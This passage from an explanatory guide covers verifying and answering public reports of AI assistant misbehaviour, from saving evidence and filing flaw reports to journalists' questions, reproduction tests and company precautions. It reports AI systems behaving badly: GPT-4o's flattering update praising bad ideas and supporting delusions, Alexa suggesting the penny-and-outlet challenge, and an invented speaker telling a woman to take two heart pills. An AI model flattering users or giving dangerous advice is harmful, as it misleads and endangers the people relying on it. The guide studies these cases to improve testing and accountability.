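The user should save the whole conversation, film the settings and saved memories, and write down the time and app version. Ideally, they should do this before updating the app or asking the assistant to explain itself.

The next step is to report the problem to the company, but its form may leave out details that developers need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through the company's own app or someone else's product. Of these details, most forms have a field only for the model's name, so the user should put the rest in the free-text box, along with the voice mode and persona. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The researchers also built a form with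 six required fields that can send one report to several developers and databases. They consulted staff from OpenAI, Google and other developers, but not from Amazon or xAI, so an Alexa or Grok user should also complain to the company directly.

A journalist should first make sure the witness exists. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes accounts that repeated other creators' words using what appeared to be AI-generated faces and voices. The journalist should also check which service the user was talking to, because on an unfamiliar website a person may have written the disturbing answer. NPR's *Millions of people are pretending to be AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a man who poses as a chatbot to see how people react when a supposed AI "goes off the rails".

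The journalist should then ask for the full session, not just the clip, and send the company questions that a general statement can't answer:

1. Have you found this conversation, and has a member of staff listened to it?
2. Does your record contain these words, and what came before them?
3. Which model, persona, memory items and hidden instructions were active?
4. Did a tool, a filter or a second model contribute to the answer?
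5. How many other conversations did you search for similar answers, and how many did you find?
6. Which parts of your explanation come from the log, and which are inference?
7. Have you changed the product since, and have you kept the old version?

If the company replies only that it takes safety seriously, the article should list the questions it didn't answer.

A researcher trying to reproduce the behavior has to match the user's subscription plan as well as the settings. According to OpenAI, free ChatGPT users get limited access to a model called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, so a tester with a free account might need several days to finish a series of tests.

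Reports should state the number of tries prominently. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, about complaints in September 2026 that ChatGPT was flattering its users again, does this in its headline, but there were only five tests. Even if a behavior never appears in five identical tries, it could still occur in up to 45% of tries. Researchers should also test quickly, because nobody outside the company can test a complaint about a voice mode after it is retired. In November, TechRadar's *I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me* reported that OpenAI was retiring older voice modes.

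Fixes need testing too. When advocacy groups complained that parents could not delete what a children's Echo Dot had remembered, Consumer Reports tested the delete button and confirmed that it didn't work. Amazon announced a fix overnight. Consumer Reports then tested the fix by asking Alexa to remember three pieces of information, including an invented name.

The company should save the conversation's log and a working copy of the assistant's current version before changing anything. It also needs someone to read complaints. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

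A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a useful model for the company's public answer. Under the draft, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes it, companies would report the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable", along with a root cause analysis. The same format would suit a frightening remark at bedtime. A good answer about Dana's conversation might read: "We listened to the remark and the ten minutes before it. The recording confirms the remark, and nobody had asked for it. The account's memory included a note about ghost stories. We suspect the note caused the remark, but we have not tested this yet."

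### Two stories from September 2026

*Texas Woman Uses ChatGPT. Then She Hears Background Noise* (Bjella, September 19, 2026) covers a woman who heard noise behind ChatGPT's voice. The headline includes ChatGPT's reply that the noise came from "other people" and that they can't hear her. The summary uses the more careful word "claimed", but the headline presents the reply as fact.

The story combines two claims that need different checks. The first, that the noise came from ChatGPT, is possible because a speech-to-speech model might produce a murmur as well as words, but the noise could also have come from a television or another app. Comparing the woman's video with the audio OpenAI had generated could settle this, if a reporter got OpenAI to preserve that audio before it was deleted, usually after 30 days.

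The second claim is that there were people in what ChatGPT called "the room next to me". The only support for this in the headline and summary is ChatGPT's own explanation, which is hard to judge without knowing what the woman asked just before it.

The Daily Dot's *That message was meant for someone else* handled an earlier, very similar story better. A TikTok user named Liz had used ChatGPT's voice feature for a grocery list, then left the microphone on while she sat in silence. The transcript showed her introducing herself as Lindsey May, a vice president of Google, at a symposium with a man named Robert. She asked ChatGPT whether it had mixed up her account with another, and it appeared to admit that it had. The video had more than 354,000 views.

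The Daily Dot concluded that a leak from another account was very unlikely. It collected reports from other users whose silences or coughs had turned into invented phrases, pointed out that Liz had asked a leading question, and found no record of such a symposium. It also contacted OpenAI and Liz. The missing symposium is weak evidence, because many company meetings leave no public record, but the other points are good. A reporter could have strengthened them by leaving the microphone on in a quiet room twenty times and publishing the transcripts.

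The other September story, *Woman Says Her Kid Was Asking Alexa Questions About Pokemon* (Ghosh, 2026), recounts a TikTok video by Kaylinn, a mother of three who had received an Echo Show as a gift. Her son, who was almost five, was asking Alexa about Pokémon. According to Kaylinn, Alexa remarked that he really liked Pokémon, then asked his age, his name and whether he had brothers or sisters. She called the questions "too personal" and said she was throwing the device out.

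Ghosh names the account and the device, quotes Kaylinn at length, and uses "allegedly" in the headline. But the line below the headline, "AI is getting out of hand, making regulations necessary", treats the allegation as established. Ghosh reports Alexa's questions as Kaylinn retells them, and a retelling can easily leave out what came between them. If her account saved recordings, Kaylinn could have checked the wording in Amazon's privacy dashboard. It would also help to know whether a child profile was in use.

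Others can test Kaylinn's report themselves because the conversation was so ordinary. A tester could play a recording of a child's Pokémon questions to an Echo Show in twenty new conversations, repeat the test with a child profile switched on, and count how often Alexa asks for a name or age. The cause may be innocent, such as a model's tendency to keep a conversation going, but parents could still reasonably object to a product that asks a four-year-old for his name.

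Both stories belong in the "alleged" category. They also show why the amount of coverage is a poor guide to how common a problem is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives shocking chatbot output that goes viral as an example of the incidents most likely to enter a public database.

### Acting before verification

Some reports are serious enough to act on before anyone has confirmed them. According to TheBlaze's *Amazon's Alexa dares young child to perform dangerous — and life-threatening — 'challenge'*, a 10-year-old asked her family's Echo Dot for a challenge, and Alexa suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into an outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Amazon updated Alexa within days.

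Blocking the suggestion was clearly right, even on one family's word. Suppose a company thinks there is only a 5% chance that such a report is true and that the advice could come up again. If so, it expects four injuries before its investigation ends. The expected harm is therefore 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 injuries, while blocking the suggestion barely inconveniences users. A precaution is worth taking when the expected harm it prevents outweighs the inconvenience it causes, and that can be true even when the report is probably false.

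The same calculation can favor waiting. If Dana's clip led the company to switch off memory for everyone, millions of people would lose a feature that some of them depend on, and only a few would be spared a fright at bedtime. If companies withdrew a feature after every viral clip, pranksters would also have a new reason to make them, besides the attention they already get. Axios reports that Husk's posts about ChatGPT's failures consistently get reactions equal to more than 10% of his follower count, while accounts of his size average under 1%.

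Small precautions can also go wrong. A new filter added in a hurry can interrupt at the wrong moment, and a badly chosen safety message is one possible explanation for the toy rabbit's line about killing.

Amazon's recent action on AI toys was much broader than its change to Alexa's challenges, but so was the evidence for it. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, Amazon removed a number of children's chatbot toys from its website. More than 150 organizations and experts had asked for this in a letter on November 23. Researchers at the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had also tested AI toys and published the risks they found, so nobody had to decide whether one parent's clip was genuine.

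The removal may still have been unfair to some manufacturers. The list includes toys from Curio, whose Grem had referred sensitive questions to adults in the BBC's test. Amazon now requires brands to get approval in advance, but Fairplay complains that it's unclear how that will work. A manufacturer with a safe toy needs to know what evidence would get it back on sale.

A company should take narrow, reversible precautions immediately and require stronger evidence for broad ones. It should also say that it is acting as a precaution, because otherwise people will take the change as proof that the report was true.

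### The flattering update that passed its tests

Informal complaints can reveal problems that a company's measurements missed. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was excessively flattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

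OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery. The company gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

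Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to the problem, because the update gave them more weight in training and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this change weakened the training signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The same users who rewarded individual flattering answers could still recognize that something was wrong after a weekend of them.

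OpenAI acted quickly once the update was public. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had seen enough in user feedback and its own monitoring to change the hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then announced that problems such as deception, hallucination and personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the other measurements looked good. It added tests for flattery, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, which would help anyone trying to match the date of a strange conversation to a version of the model.

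The GPT-4o episode is a reason to take complaints seriously, but it doesn't make a report of a single conversation much more believable. Many people complained about GPT-4o at once, and anyone could check by asking it to judge a bad idea. A report like Dana's is closer to the testers' feeling that something was off, which was too vague to prove anything but was a good reason to write a specific test before the release.

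### One report, from Monday to Friday

In an invented case, 78-year-old Ruth asks her smart speaker on Monday evening whether she has taken her heart pill. It answers, "No, you haven't. Take two now." Her prescription is for one. Her grandson Leo, who is in the room, stops her and posts a screenshot of the transcript with the caption "This speaker tried to kill my grandmother."

A reporter phones Leo and Ruth that night, and both describe the same exchange. The accurate headline is "Family says smart speaker told woman to double her heart medicine", because the claim is still unconfirmed. The possible harm is severe, so the company saves the log and a copy of the assistant's current version, then has the assistant answer all dose questions by telling people to check the label or call a pharmacist. This will annoy some users and be a real problem for those who can't read the label, so the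 company makes the change temporary.

On Tuesday the reporter visits, watches Leo sign in, and plays the day's audio from the beginning. The audio contains the sentence, and nobody in it tells the speaker what to say. The reporter also finds no persona, custom instructions or odd memories in the settings. The reporter has now authenticated the recording, and the article can add that the family did not appear to have prompted the answer.

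By Wednesday, forty strangers have asked their speakers about pills, and all got the same answer, to check the label. Several say Leo made it up. But the company changed the product before they tested it, so their results are no evidence about Monday's version.

With Ruth's permission, the company lets an outside researcher test the saved version with her account's data. The researcher plays a recording of her question in 20 new conversations, and the assistant says to take two pills in 11 of them. Ruth's account also has a vitamin D reminder that reads "take two". When the researcher removes it and repeats the test in another 20 conversations, the assistant never gives that answer. The researcher has now reproduced the behavior, and the vitamin reminder is very probably part of the cause.

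On Friday the company publishes what it found in the log. The reminder tool had returned both items, the heart pill that Ruth had not confirmed taking and the vitamin D, and the assistant merged them into one instruction. It merged them in 540 of 1,000 replays of Monday's conversation, but never when the vitamin reminder was removed. The researcher has watched the replays, so the article can say that logs confirm the cause.

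The company has also searched the previous month's conversations and found 90,000 questions about whether someone had taken a pill. In 212 of the answers, about 1 in 425, the assistant had mixed up two medicines. The company contacts those users before it announces the fix, since some may have followed the instruction.

If the audio had included Leo telling the speaker on Monday afternoon to answer "take two" whenever his grandmother asked about her pill, the reporter could have written on Tuesday that he staged the exchange. The company would have given its users a day of unhelpful answers because of a prank, but its decision would still have been right given what it knew on Monday night.
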